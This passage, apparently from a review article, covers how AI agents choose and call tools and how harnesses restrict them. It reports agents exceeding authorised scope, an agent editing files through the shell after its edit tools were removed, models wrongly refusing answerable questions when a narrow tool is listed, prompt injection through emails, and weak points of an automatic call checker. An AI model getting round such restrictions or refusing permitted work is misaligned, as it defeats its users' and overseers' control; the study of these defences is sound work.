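On ToolACE, JTPRO mainly helped the agent find the right tool. On ETID, a synthetic set of business tools that Oracle built for the study, the agent already chose the right tool 94% of the time, and most of the improvement came from better arguments. The agent chose the right ETID tool more often with GEPA, which edited only the general instructions, than with JTPRO. Overall success stayed low on SEAL-Tools, where each request needs about three calls and so has more chances for an error.

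JTPRO's edits were modest. In a version of ToolACE with 500 tools, it changed 55 descriptions. It added advice about the format of an argument to 28 of them, and compared the tool with others in far fewer. In one such comparison, it wrote that a tool named search was "NOT for general web article or paper discovery" and that the agent should prefer web_search. Ghoshal and colleagues also examined 37 groups of tools with similar names and found that the descriptions became more distinct in only six.

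The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain. JTPRO's lead over GEPA on ToolACE is seven requests. The paper describes its results as averages over five to ten runs, but every JTPRO success rate on ToolACE and ETID corresponds to a whole number of requests, which would be unlikely for averages. The paper also claims that editing the prompt and tool descriptions together beats editing either alone, but it reports no run in which JTPRO edited only the descriptions. The comparison with GEPA suggests that editing the descriptions as well as the prompt helps, but the two optimisers also differ in other ways.

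### Is one rewrite enough?

Many developers may not need JTPRO's pool, merging step and repeated rounds. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler optimiser at Microsoft on a group-chat assistant already in use. The assistant chooses among nine skills, such as searching for people or scheduling meetings, by reading each skill's description.

In the full version, a language model drafts a description from the skill's name and then rewrites it up to ten times. Each time, it receives up to five false positives, up to five false negatives and some correct cases. In the short version, it receives all the errors together and rewrites the draft only once.

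On 372 test requests, the descriptions that employees had tuned by hand gave an F1 of 79.4%. Both automatic versions averaged 79.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Hand-tuning took 120 minutes for the one skill that the researchers timed, and the optimiser took 3.8 minutes.

However, this part of the study is weak evidence about rewriting, because for seven of the nine skills the first draft already scored at least 90% on the training requests, and the full version stopped before rewriting anything. The drafts alone averaged 78.4%, a point below the hand-tuned descriptions.

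The better evidence comes from ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools, where a search component picked 20 candidate tools for each request and the agent chose among them. Across 47 tools, F1 started at about 71% and rose by 4.45 points after one rewrite, 4.65 after ten rounds and 5.07 after thirty. It made little difference whether the editing model saw false positives, false negatives or both.

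Many of ToolBench's original descriptions are fragments such as "Search Book by its name", so a first rewrite has a lot of room to improve them. The 33 tools that began with a training F1 below 65% improved by an average of 6.3 points on new requests, while the other 15 improved by 0.6. A developer whose descriptions are already carefully written should expect a gain closer to 0.6 points.

Agents sometimes confuse tools because the tools' functions overlap, which rewording can't fix. If a people search and a company knowledge search can both find who manages a team, no description will make only one of them correct. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers should suspect such an overlap when rewriting improves the score on training requests but not on new ones, and should then change the tools or add a fixed rule. Their evidence for this is thin because it rests on two of the nine skills,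 and for one of those two the rewritten description scored higher than the hand-tuned one, 81.0% to 79.4%.

### Editing the tool's code as well

*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), from Netflix, addresses the case of a company that maintains tools but often can't change the agents that call them. Any improvement the company makes to a tool reaches all of those agents. AT-AT gives a coding agent the traces of past runs and the tools' source files. The coding agent looks for recurring failures and edits descriptions or code in a single pass. AT-AT then checks that the code still runs and that no other files have changed, but it doesn't test the edits on held-out tasks before accepting them.

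In their main test, Ravichandran and colleagues used τ²-bench-verified, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations. They used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, as the agent and ran each held-out task 30 times. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Tools | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2% | 77.0% | 29.5% |
| AT-AT, descriptions and code | 59.2% | 74.7% | 36.8% |
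| AT-AT, descriptions only | 51.3% | 74.1% | 31.2% |
| GEPA, one round on the tool files | 51.5% | 76.1% | 29.3% |

Only the 7-point gain in Telecom with both kinds of edit was statistically significant. The gain in Airline was about as large, but it varied so much between tasks that it could be due to chance. In Retail, GEPA returned the original files unchanged, and they scored 0.9 points lower when tested again, which gives an idea of the noise.

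The transcripts show how code edits can help. In one airline task, a customer falsely claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier and asked for a refund. The edited tool returned the number of hours since the booking, about 321, and the agent refused. When only the descriptions were edited, the tool returned just the booking date, and the agent accepted the claim and refunded the customer. In Telecom, AT-AT added a tool that finds a phone line from its number. Without it, the agent sometimes looked up a different line on the same account and diagnosed the wrong problem.

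These cases support the idea that better descriptions cannot make up for information that a tool leaves out or presents badly. The comparison in the table is less clear because the coding agent's prompt contained excerpts from the traces in the full run, whereas in the description-only run the agent had to open the trace files itself. Other experiments without the excerpts don't show how much this mattered. Completion in Telecom rose to 47.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editing model and code edits allowed, but did not rise with the original editing model and traces from five different agents.

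Longer descriptions also cost more to run, because the harness sends them to the model with every request. Editing only the tool descriptions raised the average cost of a Telecom conversation from about 10 cents to 29. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the increases in their experiments partly to longer tool files, and say that differences in prompt caching may also have contributed.

### Choosing better or calling less

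JTPRO and the Microsoft optimiser reward the agent for choosing correctly, which does not directly discourage repeated calls. In *A Joint Optimization Framework for Enhancing Efficiency of Tool Utilization*, Wu, Meij and Yilmaz (2025) explicitly aimed for fewer calls. Their optimiser also edits the instructions and tool descriptions together, but it prompts the language model that reads the traces to judge whether the agent could have reached the same result with fewer calls. A second prompt turns this feedback into separate suggestions for the instructions and for each tool, and a third combines the suggestions from many requests into new text.

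They report up to 70% fewer "required tool calls" on StableToolBench, a benchmark with over 16,000 tools. To measure this, they capped the number of calls per relevant tool and found the lowest cap at which the agent still passed a given share of the requests. The figure is the fall in that cap, not in the average number of calls. For an agent that could restart up to five times, the cap needed to pass 25% of requests fell from 5.75 to 1.67, or by 71%. On a request with two relevant tools, that means a limit of 3 calls instead of 11.

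Setting the target at 25% makes the result look larger. This agent passed only 26.3% of requests before optimisation and 26.8% afterwards, so 25% is close to the most it could achieve, and the last few successes took many calls. At a target of 20%, the cap fell by a fifth, from 1.67 to 1.34.

The optimiser also started with unusually poor text. To imitate incomplete documentation, Wu, Meij and Yilmaz cut the instructions and every tool description down to the first sentence. In an earlier experiment, they found that the full original text alone reduced the calls the same kind of agent needed to reach a 40% pass rate from 11 to 7. Some of the optimiser's gain may therefore come from restoring what they had removed.

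Their results on RestBench, a set of requests to a film database, are easier to interpret. The agent's calls beyond the reference solution fell by nearly half, from 0.38 to 0.20 per request, which saves only about one call in every five or six requests. The share of requests on which it followed a correct sequence of calls rose from 73.4% to 76.2%.

Netflix found larger savings when it used AT-AT on three of its internal tool servers, where it allowed edits only to tool descriptions. The table shows results on held-out tasks before and after the edits.

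| Server | Test tasks | Tool calls | Failed calls | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 10 | 176 → 133 | 15 → 10 | 8 → 8 |
| Search in workplace chats | 5 | 121 → 86 | 73 → 37 | 0 → 0 |
| Engineering guidance | 11 | 114 → 76 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 8 |

On the chat server, the agent made 35 fewer calls in total and 36 fewer failed calls, so the whole reduction came from avoiding errors. On the developer tools, calls fell by a quarter, but a separate score for answer quality also fell, from 88.3% to 80.0%, so the agent may have dropped some useful calls. With only 26 tasks in total, chance could explain much of the gains or the losses.

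Ravichandran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hasan and colleagues in which fuller tool descriptions raised agents' success rate but also the number of steps they took.

None of these four studies reports separately how often an agent called a tool on requests it could have answered without one. The savings they measure come mostly from agents that needed tools and used them clumsily, so they are not evidence that an optimiser can correct the overuse Sun and colleagues measured on easy tasks.

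### New tasks, models and tools

All four studies test on requests the optimiser did not see, and most find some improvement. Ghoshal and colleagues used the same tools in training and testing, so their results don't show whether edits to one tool's description help with another. Wu, Meij and Yilmaz tested on new requests involving tools from the training set and on new requests involving other tools. The caps on calls generally fell further with tools from the training set. After a second round of optimisation, the agent made more calls than after the first, which Wu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the training requests.

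Less is known about whether optimised descriptions help other models. Ghoshal and colleagues report gains on several OpenAI models, but they did not take descriptions optimised for one model and test them on another. Ravichandran and colleagues came closer to testing this by optimising one set of tools on traces of five models from different companies. Averaged over the same five models, completion rose by 1.7 points in Airline and 2.6 in Retail and fell by 0.8 in Telecom, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Tool providers therefore have little assurance that an edit that helps one customer's agent will also help other customers' agents.

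Changes to the list of tools are a clearer problem for optimised descriptions. Zhou and colleagues optimised descriptions for agents that chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, then used them with a search component that picked candidates from all 16,000. F1 rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 when they optimised for the larger collection. A description written to separate a tool from a few known rivals may not help a search component find it among thousands.

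Ghoshal and colleagues expect JTPRO to handle new tools without starting over, because its merging step preserves older rules, but they did not test this. A new tool can make an old description ambiguous. If the shop in the example added a tool for tracking returns, "Gets the location and delivery date of a parcel" would fit both tools, and the developer would have to retest the old descriptions along with the new one.

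## Guardrails that restrict or check calls from outside the model

A model can still write a call that the developer would have refused, however carefully the developer words the prompt or tool description. In 2026, agents from more than one company exceeded the scope people had authorised. A guardrail works in the harness, where it can withhold a tool, refuse to run a call or end the task.

### Taking a tool off the list

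A developer can prevent emails by leaving send_email off the list of tools. The developer can also keep the list and restrict calls through an API setting named tool_choice. *OpenAI Functions Calling*, a developer's notes on OpenAI's API, gives four options:

- auto, the default: the model decides whether to call a tool.
- none: the model cannot call any tool.
- required: the model must call at least one tool but chooses which.
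- a named tool: the model must call that tool.

A separate setting limits the model to one call per reply, although it can make another call in its next reply. If the harness keeps the "required" setting on for the whole task, every reply must contain a call and the agent can never give its answer, so the developer has to switch back to "auto" after the first call.

Removing a tool does not always prevent an agent from doing what the tool did. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without its file-editing tools. The model, Claude Opus 5, instead edited files through the shell, a tool that runs almost any command. On 45 tasks, it came within one task of its normal result. A developer who wanted to prevent edits would have to restrict the shell as well.

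### A tool the model can see but doesn't need

*OpenAI Function Calling*, documentation from the model-serving software company Seldon, presents an empty tool list and the "none" setting as two ways to get a reply without a tool call. Both prevent calls, but the replies may differ if the tool's description is still in the model's input, because the description can affect a reply even when the model makes no call.

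*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) measured this effect with 500 pairs of questions from ten fields, with one tool per field. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" The other is about the same field but falls outside what the tool does, such as "Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?" The researchers asked six models the second kind of question, with and without the tool listed, then repeated the test with an instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer.

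| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool listed | Call rate with the tool listed | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
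| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was on the list. Unneeded calls can explain only a small part of Flash-Lite's fall, because it called the tool on 7.8% of the questions. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but when a weather tool was on the list, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called the tool on three quarters of the questions, so unneeded calls probably caused more of its errors.

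Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on which questions they may answer. The instruction raised the average to 88.0%, which supports this explanation, but it also discouraged some needed calls. On the questions that required the tool, GPT-OSS-20B's call rate fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

When the conversation already included a call to the tool, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but lost 232 others that they had got right when the tool was only listed.

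The researchers ran each question only once per condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the answers, including its own. Neither weakness is likely to explain a 76-point fall. But the scores of two of the six models barely fell, so a developer has to test the model in use, and newer models may behave differently.

A check that acts after the model has written a call leaves the tool on the model's list, where it can still influence the reply. Such a check could not have recovered most of Flash-Lite's lost answers, because in those cases there was no call to block. To prevent this influence, the developer has to leave the tool off the list for that request, and some systems use a router to choose the list.

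### Preventing invalid calls

The developer can also restrict what the model writes inside a call. A tool's schema formally describes its arguments and their types. According to OpenAI, setting `strict` to `true` in the tool's definition ensures that supported models write only arguments that fit the schema. Software can enforce this by ruling out, before the model picks each token, every token that would break the schema. For example, if the schema allows only "EUR" or "USD" as the currency, the model cannot write "euros".

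A call can fit the schema and still be wrong, for example if it refunds €500 for the wrong order. A schema can enforce a permission when the allowed values are a short, fixed list, as with the two currencies. It cannot check whether the customer has already received a refund, because that information is in the shop's database.

### One rule and three calls

A permission rule names a tool, tests the arguments of a call that the model has written, and then allows the call, denies it or asks a person. Suppose an online shop writes this rule for send_email:

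- Allow the call if every recipient has an address at shop.example.
- Ask an employee if any recipient is outside the shop and the email has no attachment.
- Deny the call otherwise.

The agent then writes three calls:

| Call | What the rule finds | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Send the weekly sales report to maria@shop.example | All recipients are inside the shop | Sends the email |
| Tell a customer, at an outside address, that a parcel is late | An outside recipient, no attachment | Shows the email to an employee and waits |
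| Send a supplier the customer list as an attachment | An outside recipient and an attachment | Refuses and tells the agent why |

The model receives the reason for the refusal in place of the tool's usual result. The agent might write to the supplier without the attachment instead, and the harness would then ask an employee.

The rule always gives the same result for the same call, whatever led the model to write it. But it checks only the recipients and the attachment, so if the agent sends Maria a report meant for Mario, the email still goes out.

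### Policies made of many rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent from rules like this one. It first applies the rules that forbid calls, then those that allow them, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an explanation to the agent by default, but a developer can have it end the task or ask the user instead.

The right rules depend on the task. An agent needs a tool for sending email if it has to email Alice, but not if it only has to summarise unread emails. In the second case the tool is a risk, because one of those emails may contain text written to make the agent forward private messages, an attack known as prompt injection. Progent therefore has a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as tool results arrive.

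A malicious email could influence those revisions too, so a separate program compares the old rules with the new ones. A revision takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no call that the old rules did not. Any other revision needs approval, such as one that newly lets the agent post to Slack, a workplace chat service. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, a revision that limits messages to that name takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

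With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it, and the agent completed its own tasks about as often. The system approved every revision to its rules automatically in this test. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of them, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones.

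Shi and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model removes whole tools before each task starts. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and reduced the agent's success at its assigned tasks more. Removing tools does not restrict the arguments of the remaining ones, such as an email's recipient, so the agent either lacks an email tool when it needs one or can write to anyone.

Other systems use a similar structure. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, when an agent starts a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, require the user to confirm the payment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer languages for writing rules about access to their cloud services. Shi and colleagues argue that such languages do not suit agents, whose permissions may have to change during a task. This limitation matters less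 for a company with a fixed rule, such as a refund limit of $100.

### Rules against ordinary mistakes

Much of the evidence on these systems concerns attacks, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out. A company may care just as much about an agent that misapplies its refund policy. Rules for this purpose often depend on earlier calls or on the company's data. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of policy compliance, uses four types, shown here with examples from an airline:

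| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Require before | The agent must look up a reservation before changing it |
| Allow list | The agent may issue refunds only as vouchers or to the original card |
| State check | The agent may cancel only if no flight in the reservation has departed |
| Forbid when | The agent may not add bags when check-in has closed |

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such rules on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures, no tool returned an error but the final database was wrong, so the record of the run showed no sign of the mistake.

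Before each change to the database, their software read the current data and checked the call against the rules. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250 runs. It rose by almost the same amount in a repeat with 750 runs. On the 26 tasks where a rule blocked at least one call, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be chance. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

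The rule about cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call and accounted for almost all of the improvement, while another rule was right only 5% of the time. The rules added little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. A company that controls its tools can therefore put the check inside the tool, where it applies to every agent.

Even with the rules, the agent failed two thirds of the runs on tasks where a rule had blocked a call. A block prevents the wrong change but does not tell the agent how to finish the task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. A program then checks the plan against the written rules. If the plan cancels a reservation without first checking whether a flight has departed, the program reports the missing step and the agent revises the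 plan. During the task, a monitor checks each call again, and after a block the agent can return to the plan to find another way to finish.

On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, all of the agent's runs with Soteria followed the written rules, compared with at most 93% for other methods. This is weak evidence for the plan, because the monitor blocks any call that would break those rules. Better evidence is that the agent's task success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 points higher than with the best alternative for each model and benchmark.

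These guardrails depend on correctly translating a company's policy into rules. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model drafted rules from the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench, and people corrected them. The resulting 45 rules for 43 tools cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two rules are stricter than the original policy, so they can block calls that the policy allows.

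### When a second model judges the call

Some conditions are hard to write as fixed rules. A rule can detect that an agent is about to delete files, but not whether "tidy up the project" was a request to delete those files. Developers can have a second model make that judgement.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking for the agent's calls. Calls that only read or search run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because users can review them through version control. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a checking model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it blocks the call, it considers it again with written reasoning. The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade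 it to allow a call.

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the second check reduced the share of harmless calls blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful ones missed to 17%. With only 52 harmful actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

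Without an automatic check, the decision often falls to a person who clicks "approve" without reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and showed each of them one request to run an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time. Anthropic ran the study itself, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

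Auto mode did much worse on a harder test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions it should have blocked, and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the checking model, because the fixed rules in the first two levels had already allowed them. These rules can therefore matter as much as the checking model.

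Whatever the rules control must also be unable to change them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project cannot turn on auto mode or turn off the permission checks. Opening someone else's code therefore does not loosen the rules.

Some systems use an agent as the checker. *ShieldAgent* (2025) extracts rules from policy documents, then plans and runs a series of steps to verify each action, which takes time. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared AGrail, another checking agent, with a single model trained for the purpose. AGrail took about eight times as long per check and was less accurate.

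A developer must also decide what happens when the checker fails. Reddy and colleagues' software runs the call if a rule crashes, so a programming error doesn't block good calls. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) blocks the call after any error or timeout. Blocking is safer for payments, but the agent cannot make any checked call while the checker is down.

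### How often a block is a mistake

A checker with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the calls it blocks, because forbidden calls are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's calls are forbidden, and a checker catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 2% of the permitted ones. Out of 10,000 calls, it blocks 95 of the 100 forbidden calls and 198 of the 9,900 permitted calls. Only 95 of its 293 blocks, or 32%, are correct.

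A longer task is more likely to have at least one permitted call wrongly blocked. If each permitted call has a 98% chance of getting through and the errors are independent, a task with 50 permitted calls has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of at least one wrong block. The table repeats both calculations with the error rates that Anthropic measured, again assuming that 1% of calls are forbidden.

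| Checker | Forbidden calls caught | Permitted calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Chance of a wrong block in 50 permitted calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 2% | 32% | 64% |
| Auto mode, quick check only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 10% | 99% |
| Auto mode, both checks | 83% | 0.4% | 68% | 18% |

In practice, a checker's errors are probably not independent. The calls in one task resemble each other, so a checker that wrongly blocks one may also block the next. Wrong blocks would then be concentrated in fewer tasks, with more in each. The proportion of blocks that are correct also depends on how common forbidden calls are. If 0.1% of calls were forbidden instead of 1%, fewer than 5% of the blocks in the first row would be correct.

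The harm from a wrong block depends on what the harness does next. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands decisions back to the user. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* ends the run at the first block. With the error rates in the first row, such a checker would cut short nearly two thirds of tasks with 50 permitted calls.

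### Caps on calls and spending

The harness can also limit a whole task without judging individual calls, by counting them and ending the task when they reach a cap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested caps on agents that answer hard research questions in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. The agents had one tool to search the web and another to open pages, each with its own cap. In some runs, the harness also showed the model how many calls it had left after each one. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts.

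| Cap on each tool | Model told how many calls remain | Accuracy | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

The agent averaged 14 searches when it could make 100, so the highest cap rarely stopped it. Such a cap mainly protects against an agent that gets stuck repeating calls. A cap of 10 cut the cost by nearly half but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The agent regained those points when the harness told it how many calls were left. Accuracy varied by about a point between runs, so these differences are uncertain. But Liu and colleagues also found that, with a cap of 100, telling the model how many calls were left helped by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

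The harness enforces the cap on tool calls, but the message about remaining calls only informs the model, which may use it well or badly. A cap allows the agent's first calls, which may not be the most useful, and models tend to use a limited number of calls poorly. A cap can also end a task between two steps that belong together, such as after the agent cancels one flight but before it books another.

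A cap on spending counts money instead. Liu and colleagues calculate the cost of a question as

cost = cost of tokens + sum over tools of (number of calls × price per call)

Under a spending cap, a free calculator uses up only the tokens needed to call it and read its result.

### Calls the agent never makes

A guardrail can enforce permissions, but it has little to act on when an agent neglects a tool, because an agent that answers from memory makes no call to inspect. This kind of failure can be more common than breaking a rule. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that agents violated no prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at business tasks that included at least one. Most failures on these tasks came from required work that the agent had left out or done wrong, which blocking forbidden calls would not have fixed.

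A rule that blocks one call can indirectly lead the agent to make another. If the harness blocks a cancellation until the agent has looked up the reservation, the agent has a reason to do so. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) checks directly for tools that the agent should have used but didn't. The check can let the agent continue, send it back with a correction or alert a person. But it runs when the agent proposes a call, so it can detect a missing lookup before a refund but apparently not an answer given without any call.

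Someone also has to decide which tool the agent should have used. For example, a shop might require a search before every answer about prices, but the harness would then require one even when the price was already in the conversation. Checking a call's name and arguments does not show whether the model needed the search.

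## Fine-tuning on examples of when to call

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, so it can teach an agent to search when its memory is unreliable. A guardrail can block a call but can't teach this. The developer collects examples in which some requests get a tool call and others get a direct answer, then trains the model to respond the same way. The hard part is deciding which examples should contain a call.

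### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, based that decision on the model's own predictions. They worked at Meta with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. They built the training data from ordinary web text in three steps:

1. After reading a few handwritten examples for each tool, the model inserted possible calls into the text.
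2. The researchers ran the calls.
3. They kept a call only if its result made the following text easier for the model to predict.

They then fine-tuned the model on the texts with the remaining calls in place. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a call to divide 400 by 1400 belongs just before "29%".

To measure how hard a text is to predict, Schick and colleagues used the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token. They averaged it over the next five tokens, with most weight on the first, and kept a call if

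L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the loss when the model has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one without the call and one with the call but not its result. The threshold τ is the minimum amount by which the call and its result must reduce the loss. Comparing against the call without its result excludes cases in which the question alone is enough to predict the next word.

Suppose the calculator's result raises the probability of "29" from 5% to 80% and leaves the next four tokens unchanged. The first token has a third of the weight, so the loss falls by ln(0.80/0.05)/3, or 0.92. The call would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0. The number of texts with calculator calls that passed fell from 3,680 at a threshold of 0.5 to 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0.

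This test measures something close to utility, so the filter also drops calls for text that the model already predicts well.

On three sets of sentences with a missing fact, Toolformer scored 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points higher than the best GPT-J model without tools. But it called the question-answering tool on 98.1% of the sentences, so the test is weak evidence of whether it had learned when not to call. It may have called so often partly because every text in its training data contained at least one call, and because during testing it started a call whenever the token that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens.

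### Turning a model's mistakes into labels

For an assistant that answers questions, a developer can label whole questions instead of positions in a text:

1. The model answers each training question several times without tools.
2. The developer compares its answers with the known answer and calculates the share that are correct.
3. If the share is above a threshold, the target is a direct answer.
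4. Otherwise, the target is a tool call followed by an answer based on the result.

The table shows two invented records.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is 20 + 20? | What is 48,213 × 90,677? |
| Correct answers in ten attempts without a tool | 10 | 1 |
| First target | "40" | A call to the calculator with 48213 * 90677 |
| Added by the harness | Nothing | 4371810201 |
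| Second target | None | "4,371,810,201" |

Training raises the probability of each target token, given the text before it. The question and the calculator's result are part of that earlier text, but they do not count towards the loss. If the result counted, the model would learn to make up results as well as request them.

Like the labels for When2Tool, these describe what one model can do. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, tested two models of similar size without tools. Llama 3.1 8B answered 62.5% of trivia questions and 51.4% of mathematics problems correctly, while Qwen2.5 7B managed 51.1% and 74.9%. Labels based on these results would differ between the two models on at least 23.5% of the mathematics problems. Training Qwen on Llama's labels would teach it to call tools for many mathematics problems it can solve alone,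 and not to call them for trivia questions it gets wrong without them.

The labels may also be wrong for a later version of the same model. If it knows facts that the earlier version lacked, or calculates more reliably, the old labels would train it to make calls it no longer needs. Fine-tuning can also change which questions a model gets right, so the labels may already be slightly out of date when training ends.

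### Training on estimated knowledge

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on labels of this kind. Each task had its own tool: a calculator for arithmetic, a search system for trivia, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, for mathematics. The table compares the trained models with untrained ones prompted to use the tool when unsure. It also gives the expected accuracy if an agent made the same share of calls on randomly chosen questions, calculated from the scores for always and never using the tool.

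| Model and task | Prompted: accuracy (call rate) | Random calls at that rate | Trained: accuracy (call rate) | Random calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, arithmetic | 90.3% (75.0%) | 90.0% | 96.7% (45.2%) | 79.3% |
| Llama, trivia | 89.5% (78.0%) | 88.5% | 91.1% (42.3%) | 76.6% |
| Llama, mathematics | 73.1% (50.1%) | 73.8% | 93.1% (55.5%) | 76.3% |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 95.7% (83.4%) | 93.7% | 97.6% (37.9%) | 79.1% |
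| Qwen, trivia | 90.4% (89.6%) | 90.2% | 90.7% (59.1%) | 76.9% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 77.1% (24.5%) | 80.1% | 93.9% (29.0%) | 81.1% |

The prompted models chose when to call a tool little better than chance, while the trained models scored 13 to 19 points above chance. Some of that margin may come from better direct answers, because the models trained on up to 10,000 questions of the same type as the test questions. On arithmetic and trivia, training cut calls by 34% to 55% without lowering accuracy. On mathematics, training mainly corrected underuse, raising the call rate by about 5 points and accuracy by 17 to 20.

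The tools in this experiment were unrealistically good. Xu and colleagues kept only search passages that contained the correct answer, then used ChatGPT to remove irrelevant ones, as they explain in an appendix. When a model chose between a tool and an answer, the prompts asked only for the tool's name, so a badly worded query could not make a call fail. With such a tool, a model that needs help almost always gets it. Real search results often failed to help in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, but a model trained on Xu and colleagues' labels would learn to search in those cases too. The labels would have to include the result of a real call to teach the model not to search when searching doesn't help.

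The labels also depend on the penalty for a call. Xu and colleagues score each model by its accuracy minus α times its call rate. The penalty α is 0.2 for the calculator, 0.4 for search and 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Suppose a tool gives the right answer 95% of the time and the model alone is right 50% of the time. With a penalty of 0.4, a call scores 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, which beats 0.50 for a direct answer. With a penalty of 0.6, a call scores 0.35, so the direct answer is better. Changing the penalty therefore changes the labels, and the developer has to train the model again.

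To avoid this, Xu and colleagues also trained models to write an answer with a confidence score. The developer can then change the threshold for calling at any time, but the model has to write an answer and a score before each call.

Developers who lack correct answers can label each question by how consistently the model answers it, on the assumption that answers it repeats are likely to be correct. This worked less well than labelling with correct answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the question is still labelled "answer directly". On arithmetic, Llama trained on these labels reached only 80.1% accuracy, at a call rate of 30.9%.

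### SMART: labelling each step

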